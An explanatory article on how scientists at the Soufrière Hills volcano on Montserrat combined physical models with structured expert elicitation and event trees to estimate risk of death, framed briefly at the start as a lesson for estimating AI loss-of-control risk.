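# Combining physical models with expert judgment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat, and what it offers AI risk estimation

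## The eruption, the scientists and the decisions they had to inform

Soufrière Hills is a volcano on Montserrat, a small British territory in the Eastern Caribbean. It began to erupt in July 1995, after about 400 years without an eruption, and continued, with pauses, until 2010. The eruption ruined the capital and drove most of the population off the island. Every few months, the authorities had to decide again where people could safely live and work. No physical model could settle this. The scientists who advised the governments of Montserrat and the United Kingdom used models for the processes they understood well enough to compute, asked experts for probabilities where they did not, and combined the two in simulations to estimate people's risk of death. Their approach is also relevant to estimating the risk of loss of control over AI, meaning a situation in which people can no longer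 reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Those estimates also have to be made without a trusted model or a long record of past cases.

### The island and the eruption

Montserrat is a tear-shaped island about 17 km long and 8 km wide, and its northern tip is about 13 km from the volcano (Baxter, Woo and Pomonis, 1998, *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat*). Baxter, Woo and Pomonis put the population before the eruption at about 12,000; other counts range from 10,500 to 11,000. The government, the port and most of the important infrastructure were in Plymouth, within reach of the volcano.

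This happened despite warnings. Swarms of earthquakes had shaken Montserrat in the 1890s, the 1930s and the 1960s, and the island had a volcano observatory until 1946, as Pyle, Mahony and colleagues (2026) recount in *The first seismo-volcanological observatory on Montserrat*. Scientists repeatedly advised the authorities to build in the north instead. The local news site Discover Montserrat, in *Volcano Still Active, But Creating New Opportunities for Montserrat, Says MVO Director* (2026), reports a talk in which Graham Ryan, director of the present observatory, reviewed this history and concluded that nobody had fully acted on the advice. After Hurricane Hugo damaged more than 90 percent of the island's buildings in 1989, much of the rebuilding took place in Plymouth. The British government also had no plan for an emergency of this kind. Clay, Barrow and colleagues (1999), in *An Evaluation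 of HMG's Response to the Montserrat Volcanic Emergency*, an independent review that the government commissioned, found that officials had improvised their arrangements as the eruption progressed.

Three years of heightened earthquake activity preceded the first steam explosions on 18 July 1995, according to *Overview of the eruption of Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (Young, Sparks, Aspinall and colleagues, 1998). Magma reached the surface around 15 November 1995 and began to form a lava dome, a mound of lava too stiff to flow away from the vent.

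A dome does most of its harm when it collapses. Its sides become unstable as it grows, and when part of it gives way, the rock shatters and runs downhill as a pyroclastic flow, an avalanche of hot rock, ash and gas that moves at about 100 km an hour. Baxter and colleagues describe a dense lower part, which keeps to the valleys and destroys almost everything there, and a cloud of ash and air above it. The cloud is up to 200 metres high and 150 to 250°C. It can spill over the valley sides, and it typically kills about nine in ten of the people it catches. A pyroclastic surge, a thinner and more turbulent form that violent explosions can produce, may reach 400 km an hour, and surges at other volcanoes have crossed ridges as high as the hills in the middle of Montserrat. Explosions also throw out rock and pumice, and a piece of pumice 10 cm across can kill a person in the open. Heavy ash brings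 down roofs, and the finest ash contains a form of silica that can cause chronic lung disease after long exposure. The observatory could sometimes detect danger in advance, but the warning might be only minutes.

On 25 June 1997 a dome collapse sent pyroclastic flows through evacuated land in the east of the island and killed at least 19 people, all of whom had entered the official Exclusion Zone against advice. Clay and colleagues count 19 confirmed deaths, slides by the volcanologist Steve Sparks (2009) give 20, and *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat* (Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge, 2009) gives 21. Interviews with survivors, which Baxter and colleagues cite, showed that people inside the zone had taken the extra risk for some benefit to themselves. The zone that scientists and officials had drawn would have protected these people if they had been kept out of it, so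 a better forecast would not obviously have helped.

Flows destroyed Plymouth shortly afterwards, and the island's only airport closed. Violent explosions followed in the autumn, and the most extreme event of the crisis came on 26 December 1997. By then, Clay and colleagues estimate, about 90 percent of the residents had moved home at least once and more than two-thirds had left Montserrat. A government count in early November had found 4,089 people. Ryan puts the low point at about 2,500 and the present population at about 5,000. The private economy collapsed, and the island came to depend on British aid. Activity eased from March 1998, but a new dome appeared in November 1999. In all, the volcano had five very active episodes of dome growth.

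### Why nobody could simply clear the area

Most eruptions are short, and the usual response is to quickly evacuate a wide area and wait. Baxter and colleagues explain that this did not suit Montserrat because by January 1998 the Exclusion Zone already covered more than half the island, and what remained was a strip of land with the sea on three sides. Each further kilometre of safety margin took up much of the remaining land. Sparks's slides include the remark that the island was "exactly the wrong size for an eruption". It was too small for a wide margin but large enough that its northern end might be tolerably safe.

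The only wide evacuation still possible was to abandon Montserrat. That would have removed the danger entirely, and most residents did leave. But the island had governed itself since 1961, and its elected ministers looked for solutions that would keep a community there. The northern third was largely undeveloped when the eruption began, and the island had no room for a second set of ports, hospitals and schools. A sudden evacuation by sea or helicopter might also have failed, because ash or rough conditions could stop both boats and helicopters, and the scientists thought the existing plan for one was badly flawed.

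The remaining task, which Baxter and colleagues liken to "crisis micro-management", was to draw and redraw lines between neighbouring districts. Officials had to know how much more dangerous one district was than the next one up the coast over the coming six months, and whether the difference justified making several hundred people leave their homes.

### The quarrel on Guadeloupe

Volcanologists in the region had already had a bad experience of advising under this sort of pressure. In 1902 an eruption of Montagne Pelée on Martinique destroyed the town of St Pierre and killed as many as 29,000 people, partly because political priorities had come before public concern. When the volcano on Guadeloupe, another French island, became restless in 1976, the authorities were determined not to repeat that disaster and ordered a large evacuation that lasted several months, but the eruption never developed.

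Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, recalls that the scientists argued in public with one another, with journalists and with politicians at the height of the crisis, and that once the danger had passed, critics, including other scientists, attacked the advice and volcanology lost much of its credibility.

An evacuation before an eruption that does not come is not in itself a mistake. If the chance of a deadly eruption is one in five, four such evacuations out of five will look unnecessary afterwards, and all five may have been right. But nobody can make that defence if the advisers never stated a chance, or if each stated a different one to a different newspaper. (Researchers have since gone back to the Guadeloupe evidence to ask what probability it would have supported.)

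Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo, who both later worked on the Montserrat assessments, proposed in 1994 that scientists in the next crisis use a formal procedure. They suggested the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues at Delft University of Technology had developed for risk studies at the European Space Agency. Each expert first answers questions whose answers are known or will become known, and the analyst then gives more weight to the experts who do well on them. The experts do not have to agree or persuade one another, because a fixed rule combines their answers, and anyone can check the calculation.

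The Soufrière Hills eruption began not long after. Scientists with different specialisms came and went, and despite close monitoring they disagreed widely about what the volcano would do next. The team drew up test questions in the first weeks and held its first elicitation in August and September 1995. By Aspinall's account this was the first use of such a procedure in a volcanic emergency, and more than seventy scientists and technical staff took the test over the following decade. He argues that polling people semi-confidentially gave junior and local staff some influence, and let everyone give a view on life-and-death matters without having to defend it before politicians or the press. He also concedes that many volcanologists were unfamiliar with subjective probability and reluctant to use it, and that a crisis team may not be able to spare the trained facilitator the procedure needs.

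### Who advised and who decided

The Montserrat Volcano Observatory (MVO) monitors the volcano and gives day-to-day advice, including recommending changes to the official hazard level. In December 1997, after the June deaths and the autumn explosions, a separate Risk Assessment Panel carried out the first full assessment, around a meeting in Antigua. A standing Scientific Advisory Committee (SAC) later replaced the panel, and its formal start was probably in 2003. Aspinall and Wadge (2015) give that year in *Risk assessment case history*, and Sparks, who chaired both bodies, gives July 2003. The University of Bristol, where Sparks and later Aspinall held chairs, gives 2002 in *Volcanic Risk Reduction*, its account of the impact of its research.

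The British government, which is responsible for the risk the volcano poses to the islanders, appointed both bodies. At first the experts met about every six months. According to *Volcano risk analysis*, a British government (DFID) project page, committee members visit once a year at the UK's expense. They depend on the observatory for their data, but Aspinall and Wadge defend the separation because it brings in independent people who take a longer view and don't also have to answer calls when the volcano is active. The governments, not the MVO or the SAC, decide who must leave their homes.

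Aspinall proposed the method, ran the risk assessments from 1997, and is an author of much of the published account of how well they worked. The reports are public, and his several roles don't justify dismissing the account, but they are a reason to look for outside checks where they exist.

### Hazard, risk and two kinds of uncertainty

In ordinary speech hazard and risk are much the same thing. The Montserrat scientists kept them apart, following definitions that UNESCO had proposed for volcanoes:

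risk = value × hazard × vulnerability

Hazard is the probability that a harmful event will affect a given area within a given time. Value is the amount that could be lost there, such as the number of lives, and vulnerability is the proportion of that value the event would destroy. Suppose 200 people live in a valley, a pyroclastic flow has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching it next year, and a flow would kill 90 percent of them. Multiplying value, hazard and vulnerability gives 200 × 0.01 × 0.9, or 1.8 deaths a year on average.

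No actual year would match that average, because nobody dies in ninety-nine years out of a hundred and 180 people die in the other. The assessments therefore also gave the chance that one person in a given place would be killed (individual risk) and the chance that a given number or more would die together (societal risk). Aspinall and Wadge accordingly define volcanic risk on Montserrat as the probability that a volcanic hazard will harm a person within a specified time, and mostly leave out damage to buildings.

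Under this definition, the authorities could reduce risk only through value and vulnerability, because nobody can lower the hazard in a valley below a growing dome. An exclusion zone reduces value by moving people out, and a stronger roof or an earlier warning reduces vulnerability.

Uncertainty about the hazard came from two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The magma reservoir under Soufrière Hills had a definite size, but nobody knew what it was, and better measurements might have narrowed the range. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation in the process itself, such as the wind direction on the day of an explosion, and more study of the volcano does not remove it. The distinction is not always clear, because the direction in which a dome will collapse may look random today and become partly predictable once somebody has watched several collapses.

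Expert elicitation is a structured way to get experts to express their uncertainty about defined quantities or events as numbers. A geologist who calls a large explosion "unlikely" may mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, and an official deciding whether a school should be open cannot tell which. In an elicitation, the facilitator asks a precise question about a stated period, and each expert answers with a probability or with a range they think very probably contains the true value. The answers are still opinions, but others can combine them, use them in calculations and compare them with what happens.

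### The volcano now

The volcano has not erupted since 2010, but the committee still meets. In its thirty-first preliminary statement, of 6 November 2026, it judged unrest to be low and declining, with no sign that eruptive activity is about to resume (Discover Montserrat, *Soufrière Hills Volcano Continues to Show Declining Levels of Unrest, MVO Reports*, 2026). The ground is still swelling, but more slowly. Low-frequency earthquakes have stopped over the past twelve months; a year earlier, the committee had noted higher rates of them since 2024 (Discover Montserrat, *Preliminary Statement on the Soufrière Hills Volcano from SAC 30*, 2025). Shallow earthquakes of another type continue at the raised rate that began in 2019, and the dome is still hot.

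Explosions and pyroclastic flows remain possible near the vent. The committee thinks they are improbable within the next year and that detectable signals would probably come first. The observatory is blunter in its weekly bulletins. In May 2026, after a week with 59 earthquakes, one of magnitude 3.7, it kept the hazard level at 1 but warned that flows could occur "at any time without warning" on any side of the volcano, according to Discover Montserrat's *MVO Says Volcano Activity Remains Low Following Recent Earthquakes* (2026). Zone V, which includes Plymouth, is still closed to the public.

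In his 2026 talk, Ryan gave a 15.6 percent chance of significant volcanic activity within a year and about a 48 percent chance of renewed activity over thirty years. A constant yearly chance of 15.6 percent would add up to more than 99 percent over thirty years, so either the scientists expect the yearly chance to fall steeply as the volcano stays quiet, or "significant" activity includes lesser events than "renewed" activity does.

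## Deciding what to take from physical models and what to ask experts

The January 1998 risk assessment took its event probabilities from a companion report on the volcano's hazards, which the scientists who had met in Antigua completed on 18 December 1997. They split each question into parts that were easier to estimate. If a numerical model could compute a part, they asked the experts only how uncertain the model's inputs were. Otherwise, they asked the experts for the probability itself.

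A volcanologist asked how likely ash is to bring down roofs in a village over the next six months has to judge the volcano, the weather and the strength of the roofs at once. The scientists split the question. They asked experts how likely an explosion of a given size was, then used weather records to find the chance that high-altitude wind would carry the ash toward the village, a plume model to estimate its thickness on arrival, and studies of roofs to estimate the chance of collapse. Baxter and colleagues considered an explosion ten times as powerful as their reference, the explosion of September 1996. They put the chance of such an explosion over six months at 1 in 1,000 with the ash blowing east or west, and 1 in 8,500 with the ash blowing north or north-west, over the inhabited areas. The second figure is lower because the wind at those heights blows to the north or north-west only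 about a tenth of the time.

In 2009 Aspinall and colleagues still described the practice as using measurements and physical models wherever possible, and elicitation where understanding was "more empirical or qualitative". Aspinall and Wadge list computer models of hazardous processes among the SAC's regular inputs, along with elicited probabilities and knowledge of other dome volcanoes. The rule of using models wherever possible does not specify how good a model has to be before it replaces an expert, and the scientists decided that separately for each hazard.

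### Magma in the conduit

Magma rises from its chamber to the surface through a passage called the conduit. With a reliable model of this flow, scientists could have answered many of the authorities' questions, including how fast the dome would grow and whether the volcano could produce a far larger explosion.

The scientists knew the depth of the magma chamber best, at about 5 to 6 km. Experiments showed that the minerals in the lava form only at the pressures found at that depth. Water trapped inside the crystals indicated the same pressures, and the earthquake and ground-movement data were consistent with them. The scientists could only set limits on the pressure driving the magma upward. It had to exceed about 4 megapascals, roughly forty times atmospheric pressure, because it was supporting a dome 250 metres high. It was probably below about 20 megapascals, because a higher pressure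 would have broken the surrounding rock. Nobody knew how the pressure had changed during the eruption.

Melnik and Sparks (1999), in *Nonlinear dynamics of lava dome extrusion*, describe the usual starting point for a model, which is Poiseuille's law for slow flow through a pipe:

Q = π D⁴ ΔP / (128 μ L)

Here Q is the volume of magma that emerges each second, D is the diameter of the pipe and L its length. The viscosity μ is the magma's resistance to flow, and ΔP is the pressure left over after supporting the weight of the magma column. If the conduit is a long crack, with a narrow width w and a breadth b, the corresponding law is:

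Q = b w³ ΔP / (12 μ L)

Flow through a round conduit grows with the fourth power of its diameter D, and flow through a crack of known breadth grows with the cube of its width w. If the conduit is twice as wide as estimated, the flow is therefore 16 times as great in a round conduit and 8 times as great in a crack. The Antigua scientists stated their uncertainty for the cross-sectional area, which flow models put at 1,000 to 1,500 square metres, give or take as much as a factor of two. They did not know whether the conduit was a pipe or a crack. In a pipe, flow grows with the square of the area, so doubling the area quadruples the flow. In a crack, doubling the area makes the flow eight times as great if the crack is twice as wide, but only twice as great if it is twice as broad.

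The viscosity was a worse problem, because magma can become more than a billion times stiffer as it rises, loses gas and solidifies, and nobody had well-established flow laws for a material that changes so much.

They could measure the flow because the observatory tracked the dome's volume, but they could not use the law to work out from the flow alone what was happening below. Melnik and Sparks (2005), in *Controls on conduit magma flow dynamics during lava dome building eruptions*, report that the flow rose in May 1997 from a typical 2–3 cubic metres a second to 7–8, roughly a threefold increase. The law reproduces this if the driving pressure tripled, if the viscosity fell to a third, if the conduit widened by 32 percent (1.32⁴ is about 3), or if some mixture of the three occurred. These explanations have different implications for the future. Fresh hot magma had reheated the chamber at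 some point, and if it was still arriving, the eruption might last longer and grow larger than if the reheating had happened centuries earlier. The dome's growth rate could not distinguish these cases, and most of the other signals came from the top 2 km of the system and masked deeper activity.

The experts could take the conduit model into account when they gave their own probabilities, but the scientists did not use it to compute them. According to volcanic theory, stiff magma in a narrow conduit is a major reason why dome eruptions seldom turn into very large explosions. The scientists were also wary of their newest ideas about the eruption, many of which had not yet passed peer review, and treated them as working hypotheses.

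### Ash and pumice

A fourth power also governs the height of the ash column above an explosion, but here it reduces the effect of errors in the input. The height rises with about the fourth root of the intensity, which is the mass that leaves the vent each second. Theory and records of historic eruptions give similar values for this relationship. If the assumed intensity is twice the true value, the calculated height is only 19 percent too high.

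Estimating intensity from column height is less certain. Observations of the explosion of 17 September 1996 put its column between 11.5 and 14 km high, and the upper height implies 2.2 times the intensity of the lower. The scientists used 13 km, which gave an intensity of 7.5 million kilograms a second, and took the erupted volume to be 3 million cubic metres. They then considered explosions 3, 10 and 30 times as intense. Worldwide data suggested that when intensity rises by some factor, the amount erupted rises by 2.5 times that factor.

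In the table below, the heights for the larger explosions follow from the fourth-root rule and the volumes from the 2.5 rule. The effects are those Baxter and colleagues describe.

| Explosion | Column height | Volume erupted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, September 1996 | 13 km | 3 million m³ | Heavy ash on evacuated Plymouth |
| 3 times | 17 km | 23 million m³ | Little danger to inhabited areas if people go indoors and wear helmets |
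| 10 times | 23 km | 75 million m³ | Some roofs collapse under the ash, more if the wind blows north-west |
| 30 times | 30 km | 225 million m³ | Serious damage in the nearer zones, marginal effects in the far north |

(Baxter and colleagues themselves put the column of the largest explosion at 34 km, a little above the plain fourth-root figure.)

Falling pumice and ash was the best-modelled hazard, but part of the model was a curve fitted to other eruptions. The height of the eruption column and the wind determine how far a piece of pumice of a given size can travel, and models of this had matched field observations. The theory of ash thickness was not advanced enough to use directly, so the scientists relied on a pattern in real deposits, where thickness halves over a fixed distance that is greater for taller columns. To allow for the wind, they used unpublished measurements of old ash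 layers from Montagne Pelée on Martinique.

At the end, the scientists used judgment again to set error margins. They gave the thickness an error of 20 percent after comparing their method with real eruptions. They gave the number of large pumice fragments an error of 50 percent because they knew of only two studies that had measured the proportion of large fragments in such deposits. They worked through three combinations of explosion and wind in detail. A computer could have run many more, but Baxter and colleagues reckoned this would take many months.

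Baxter and colleagues list eleven kinds of event that could each cause five or more casualties in the next six months, with an approximate probability and an expected death toll for each. Multiplying each probability by its death toll and adding the results gives a total of about one death, of which ash fall contributes about 3 percent. Nearly all the rest comes from pyroclastic flows, surges and sideways blasts, which the scientists handled mainly by judgment. The ash model still had a practical use, because it showed that shelter and stronger roofs would help against falling ash. Distance was the only protection against surges and the largest flows.

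### Pyroclastic flows

The assessment considered dome collapses of 10, 30 and 100 million cubic metres that would send flows down the Belham valley, close to the inhabited district of Salem. It put their chances over six months at about 1 in 10, 1 in 125 and 1 in 2,000, respectively. It then needed the share of people in each zone that such a flow would hit.

The scientists used models of how far a flow would travel to mark out the general areas at risk. But a working group estimated the percentages by judgment, as ranges, for every event and every zone, taking account of the shape of the ground and where people lived in each zone. Baxter and colleagues write that they felt this was "superior to any more formal modelling approach". Elsewhere in the same assessment, they call numerical modelling generally preferable for most hazards, and they expected flow models to become usable later. They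 preferred judgment here because they considered the flow models of 1998 less well constrained than the ash models.

There is a good case for asking experts who know the ground, because they can allow for local differences, which a model cannot do if it gives only the length of the flow. A house on a ridge and a house by the stream face different dangers from the same flow. The zone nearest the boundary held only 134 people, so a few households could change the percentage affected a great deal.

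But Baxter and colleagues do not test the claim. They do not compare the group's percentages with a model's output or with the damage from an earlier flow. The group also had much better grounds for judging the sort of flow the observatory had watched many times than for judging a collapse of 100 million cubic metres, which was estimated to kill about 115 people.

Surges were harder still. Volcanologists did not understand what had caused some of the worst, such as the one at Mount Lamington in Papua New Guinea in 1951. Material from an explosion can rise in a tall column, or it can fall back and feed surges along the ground. No model could predict which would happen. By the assessment's figures, an explosion ten times the reference was nearly twice as likely to produce dangerous surges as a dangerous fall of ash, and the surges would kill about 100 people, compared with 10 to 40 for the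 ash. The judgment that surges were more likely accounts for about a fifth of all the expected deaths.

### An eruption the island had never seen

The experts had the least evidence to go on when they considered an explosion 100 times as intense and 250 times as large as the one in September 1996, or about 750 million cubic metres of material. Geologists had found no sign of such an eruption on Montserrat. Very few of that size had happened anywhere in the Caribbean in the last 30,000 years, all from volcanoes on Dominica and St Lucia.

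Worldwide, an eruption of this scale happens about once in 25 years, and there are about 1,500 volcanoes that might produce it. If every volcano were equally likely to be the next, the chance for any one of them would be:

1 / (25 × 1,500) = 1 in 37,500 per year

That is 1 in 75,000 for the six months that the assessment covered.

This is only a starting point, because Soufrière Hills was not an average volcano. It was erupting, and most of the 1,500 were not. If, for illustration, one volcano in thirty is active at a given time and all the great explosions come from those 50, the same worldwide rate gives each of them a chance of 1 in 1,250 per year. There was also a precedent for an explosion late in an eruption. Lascar, in Chile, had been growing a dome for nine years when it exploded in 1993, with a column 25 km high. By the fourth-root rule, that explosion was about 14 times as intense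 as the Montserrat reference.

Petrology, the study of the rock itself, pointed the other way. Large sustained explosions need magma to rush out of the chamber within minutes or hours. Magmas that do this usually contain few crystals, though some have up to 35 percent. The Soufrière Hills magma was 60 to 70 percent crystals, which made it very stiff. Its pumice was 30 to 60 percent denser than the pumice such eruptions typically leave. The magma system also looked small, and magma was already reaching the surface freely. Many scientists therefore thought the volcano was the wrong type for such an eruption and put the chance of one below what the regional and worldwide figures alone would suggest.

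The scientists still would not put the probability of a great eruption at zero. Every volcano that has had a great eruption had a first one, and nothing in its record before then gave warning. The scientists also said they did not understand the deep system well enough to rule one out, because they did not know the viscosity of the magma in the chamber or the width of the conduit.

The island's own record is too short to show that Montserrat is safer than an average volcano. If such eruptions came at random at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 30,000 years. So 30,000 years without one give fair grounds for rejecting only rates above 1 in 10,000, and the worldwide average is lower than that, at 1 in 37,500. Any case that Montserrat is safer than average has to come from petrology.

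The risk calculation multiplies probabilities along each chain of events, so a zero anywhere would have removed the whole chain, however many people it might kill. Leaving the event out would have had the same effect. The authorities were choosing where people should live, so they would have had to assume some probability anyway. Any number for an event with no local record can be criticised as falsely precise, and the experts were expressing how implausible they found the eruption rather than measuring how often it happens. In the published ranking of events, the largest explosion is 30 times the reference, and the 100-fold eruption does not appear.

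### What later models changed

The conduit theory improved quickly, but this did not make forecasting easier. Melnik and Sparks first tried a model that left out crystal growth in the rising magma. It could match the initial flow rate of one episode of dome growth, 1.8 cubic metres a second, but predicted a dome about 600 metres high when the real one had reached about 120. They then added the effect of crystals that form as the magma rises and loses gas.

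Magma that rises slowly has time to grow crystals, which stiffen it and slow it further, while magma that rises fast stays runny. At chamber pressures above about 10 megapascals, the flow is too fast for crystals to matter, and the new model behaves much like Poiseuille's law. Below that, the same pressure and conduit can sustain more than one steady flow rate, and the system can jump between them. In this range, a 20 percent change in the conduit's width can change the flow more than tenfold, whereas Poiseuille's law gives a factor of two. A dome collapse can also cause a jump, because it suddenly removes weight from the top of the column.

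Melnik and Sparks's model explained how flow rates at Soufrière Hills and at Mount Unzen in Japan had varied by a factor of more than 50 without any change in the magma's composition. It also predicted high gas pressure in the top few hundred metres of the conduit, which fitted the shallow earthquakes and the 85 short explosions between August and October 1997. But Melnik and Sparks had to choose values for crystal growth and stiffness that fitted this eruption, so the model's agreement with the data they used is not independent support. They concluded that the behaviour could under some circumstances become "inherently unpredictable", and that better measurements would not remove the sensitivity.

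Their 2005 model added a chamber that refills from below, and it produced regular swings between fast and slow flow, with periods like those seen at real domes. The period depends mainly on the chamber's volume, and they tried values from 0.5 to 50 cubic kilometres. The forecast therefore depended on a quantity that scientists in 1997 had been unable to determine. Experts continued to supply estimates that the physical models could not provide. In 2013 a panel estimated the probabilities for a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes and signs, to forecast what the volcano would do.

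Flow modelling changed much more. By 2020 the volcano had been quiet for a decade, and the question was whether what remained of the dome might still collapse onto land that people wanted to use again. *Volcanic Hazard Assessment for an Eruption Hiatus, or Post-eruption Unrest Context* (2020), by statisticians and volcanologists from American institutions and the University of Edinburgh, splits this question into three parts, much as the Antigua scientists would have done: whether the eruption is over, how often flows occur if it is not, and where a flow would go.

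For the first part, the team used the recorded lengths of 177 dome-building eruptions around the world. These have a long tail, with most eruptions ending within a few years and a few lasting many decades, so an eruption that has already lasted a long time may well have a long time left. An earlier version of the model, which assumed that Soufrière Hills was still in the state it had entered in 1995, gave a median forecast of 35 to 47 more years of activity. That assumption had become hard to defend, because the volcano had produced between 30 and 260 flows a year while it was active, and the team counted none from 2013 to 2020.

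Nobody could measure the new, much lower rate of flows, but the team found a way to do without it. Suppose the eruption is still going and flows come at random, at an average of λ per year. The chance of seeing seven years without a flow, and then at least one in the following five, is:

e^(−7λ) × (1 − e^(−5λ))

At one flow a year this is about 0.1 percent, because seven quiet years would be very unlikely. At one flow a century it is about 5 percent, because flows are rare. At one a decade it is about 20 percent, close to the highest value the formula can reach. The full model gives lower figures because it allows for the possibility that the eruption has already ended, in which case quiet years are expected. It also peaks at about one flow a decade. The team used that worst case throughout. For one of the forecast periods it examined, the chance of a flow came to at most about 9.5 percent,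 whatever the true rate.

To predict where a flow would go, the team used TITAN2D, which simulates avalanches over a map of the real terrain. One run takes minutes to hours on a supercomputer, and a hazard map needs thousands to millions of runs. The team ran about 2,000, with different volumes and starting directions, and used the results to fit an emulator at each point on the map. An emulator is a statistical model that estimates, within milliseconds, how deep the simulated flow would be in a case nobody has run, and how uncertain that estimate is. A complete map then took about a minute on a laptop.

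If a flow is equally likely to start in any direction, the chance that one reaches Plymouth within a year is about 150 in a million, or 1 in 6,700, with a 95 percent range of 9.4 to 630 in a million. Over twenty years the chance is about 1,100 in a million, far less than twenty times the yearly figure, because the eruption is more likely to have ended as time passes. The yearly chance rises to 260 in a million if every flow starts toward the north-west, and falls to 8.6 in a million if every flow starts toward the east, as most have done. The simulator provides no basis for choosing between these assumptions about direction, and the team names expert elicitation as one possible basis.

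The one-year figures were in line with those the SAC had reached separately through expert estimates and elicitations. The team calls this reassuring but not a validation, because the methods are so different. Both sets of figures could also contain the same mistakes, since both draw on the record of this eruption and the modelling was done under the committee's auspices. By 2020 the committee and the observatory were using the method to prepare a new hazard map of the island.

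## Writing the questions and running the elicitation

In August 1995, about a month after the first steam explosions, the scientists on Montserrat needed a way to calculate with opinions that differed widely. They drew an event tree, a diagram in which each event branches into the events that could follow it, and put a probability on every branch. Each probability is conditional, meaning that it is the chance of that event if everything before it on the path has already happened. The chance of a whole sequence is the product along its path:

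P(A, then B, then C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the experts give a 60 percent chance that magma is causing the unrest, a 30 percent chance that it then comes out in an explosion, and a 20 percent chance that the explosion sends pyroclastic flows down a particular valley. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 3.6 percent.

### The tree of 1995 and 1996

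Aspinall published a simplified version of the first Montserrat tree. It starts with unrest, then splits by whether magma is the cause, whether the first magma to emerge forms a dome or explodes, and whether the activity then stops, continues or escalates. Later branches separate pyroclastic flows that stay in the Tar River valley, on the east side of the volcano, from flows that go north or west.

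The team elicited probabilities for the next six months in three rounds, in August and September 1995, on 30 March 1996 and on 27 August 1996. A dome had appeared in November 1995, so by the second round the outcomes of the early branches were known, and the experts could concentrate on what a growing dome would do. The published diagram marks the course the eruption actually took.

The diagram's only labels for explosions are "small", "big" and "large", and a reader can't tell which one fits the explosion of 17 September 1996, three weeks after the third round. The questions the team answered may have been more exact. By the end of 1997, the scientists were defining explosions as multiples of the September 1996 one, so that anyone who could measure an ash column could later tell which kind had occurred.

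Volcanologists at the US Geological Survey had been drawing event trees since the early 1980s, first for Mount St Helens. Their general version has nine steps, ending with the death of one person: the volcano becomes restless, magma is the cause, the magma erupts, the eruption has a given size, it produces a given hazard, the hazard travels in a given direction, it reaches a given distance, the person is there, and the person dies. The early Montserrat tree stopped at flows in broad areas, and a separate simulation estimated the deaths.

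The American approach also relies more on frequencies. The user starts with the frequency at which similar unrest has led to an eruption and adjusts it as new signs appear. This works well where past unrest is well recorded. More than half of the magma intrusions at Kilauea in Hawaii end in an eruption, but only one or two in ten episodes of unrest do so at the large volcanic centres that produce silica-rich magma.

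In 1995, past frequencies gave conflicting estimates of the chance of an eruption on Montserrat. The island had had three earthquake swarms in the previous hundred years or so, none of which led to an eruption. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the record, gives a 1 in 5 chance of an eruption from that history. But the volcano had now also produced steam explosions, and worldwide about 40 percent of the steam explosions that catalogues list separately accompanied an eruption of magma. That figure is probably too low, because catalogues often leave out steam explosions that begin a larger eruption. The team had to judge which record was more relevant, and formal elicitation let them do this openly and test the people judging.

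The American authors also warn that unnecessary branches can push the final probability down, because people are reluctant to write 99 percent. If a path has three steps that are each 99 percent certain and the expert writes 90 percent for each, the product falls from 0.97 to 0.73, and the probability of reaching any later point on the path is a quarter too low. They still recommend keeping a separate branch for an event that is very unlikely but would kill many people.

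### Wording the questions

A target question is one whose answer the risk assessment needs and nobody knows. A more recent elicitation, whose organisers published every question, shows how difficult these are to write. It concerned Kolumbo, an undersea volcano near the Greek island of Santorini, where gas from an eruption in 1650 killed tens of people. *The Kolumbo Volcanic Field, Greece* (Bevilacqua, de' Michieli Vitturi and colleagues, 2025) describes how 15 specialists answered 64 target questions, which the organisers had arranged along a new event tree. The organisers included Aspinall and Sparks, who had led the work on Montserrat.

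Every question about the future needs a time window, because a probability is meaningless without one. A 10 percent chance over six months becomes 19 percent over a year if conditions stay the same. The Montserrat team used six months in the 1990s, and Aspinall and Wadge give twelve months as typical of the later assessments. At Kolumbo, which was not erupting, the organisers chose thirty years because they were writing for planners. The American authors add that a forecast should look no further ahead than its data reach back. By that standard, the few weeks of monitoring the Montserrat team had in September 1995 were not enough for a six-month forecast, and the team also needed the record of other volcanoes.

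The facilitator, who runs the elicitation, also has to state the conditions the experts should assume. Otherwise, as Aspinall points out, one expert may assume the dome keeps growing while another assumes it stops, and their answers will differ even if they agree about the volcano. No list of conditions is complete, so each expert has to give a wider range to allow for whatever the list leaves out.

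A good question also lets people agree afterwards on whether the event happened. *Questionnaires adopted in the Kolumbo elicitation* (2025), by Bevilacqua and colleagues, defines a "major tsunami" as a wave at least one metre high on the north-east coast of Thera, Santorini's main island. The organisers did less well with "major unrest", which they left for the group to discuss.

They also asked how the next eruption would compare in size with that of 1650. The possible answers were "similar", at least ten times smaller, and at least ten times larger, and they told the experts that these covered every case. But they defined "similar" as within a factor of three in one sentence and within a factor of ten in the next. Under the first definition, an eruption a fifth the size of the 1650 one fits none of the answers. Elsewhere they asked for a volume of gas in cubic metres and then told the experts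 to answer in percent. These were experienced people with months to prepare, and a team in the middle of an eruption would have much less time to check.

A longer list of questions lets the analyst divide a hard question into easier ones, but the experts have less time to think about each. In the Kolumbo elicitation, each expert gave three numbers for each of 64 target questions and 20 test questions, or 252 numbers before any revisions. In January 1998, Baxter and colleagues used a list of only eleven events.

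### Three numbers for each answer

The experts give a 5 percent, a 50 percent and a 95 percent value. An expert who gives 10, 15 and 27 km for the height of an ash column thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the true height is below 10 km, a 50 percent chance that it is below 15 km, and a 95 percent chance that it is below 27 km. The true value should therefore fall between the outer two values nine times in ten. The middle value need not be halfway between them.

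Older methods asked experts for a single best guess. Aspinall objects that this conceals how unsure the expert is and makes errors on different scales hard to compare. An error of 3, for example, matters far more for a height in kilometres than for one in metres. If experts give ranges instead, the analyst can count how often the true value falls inside them, whatever the units.

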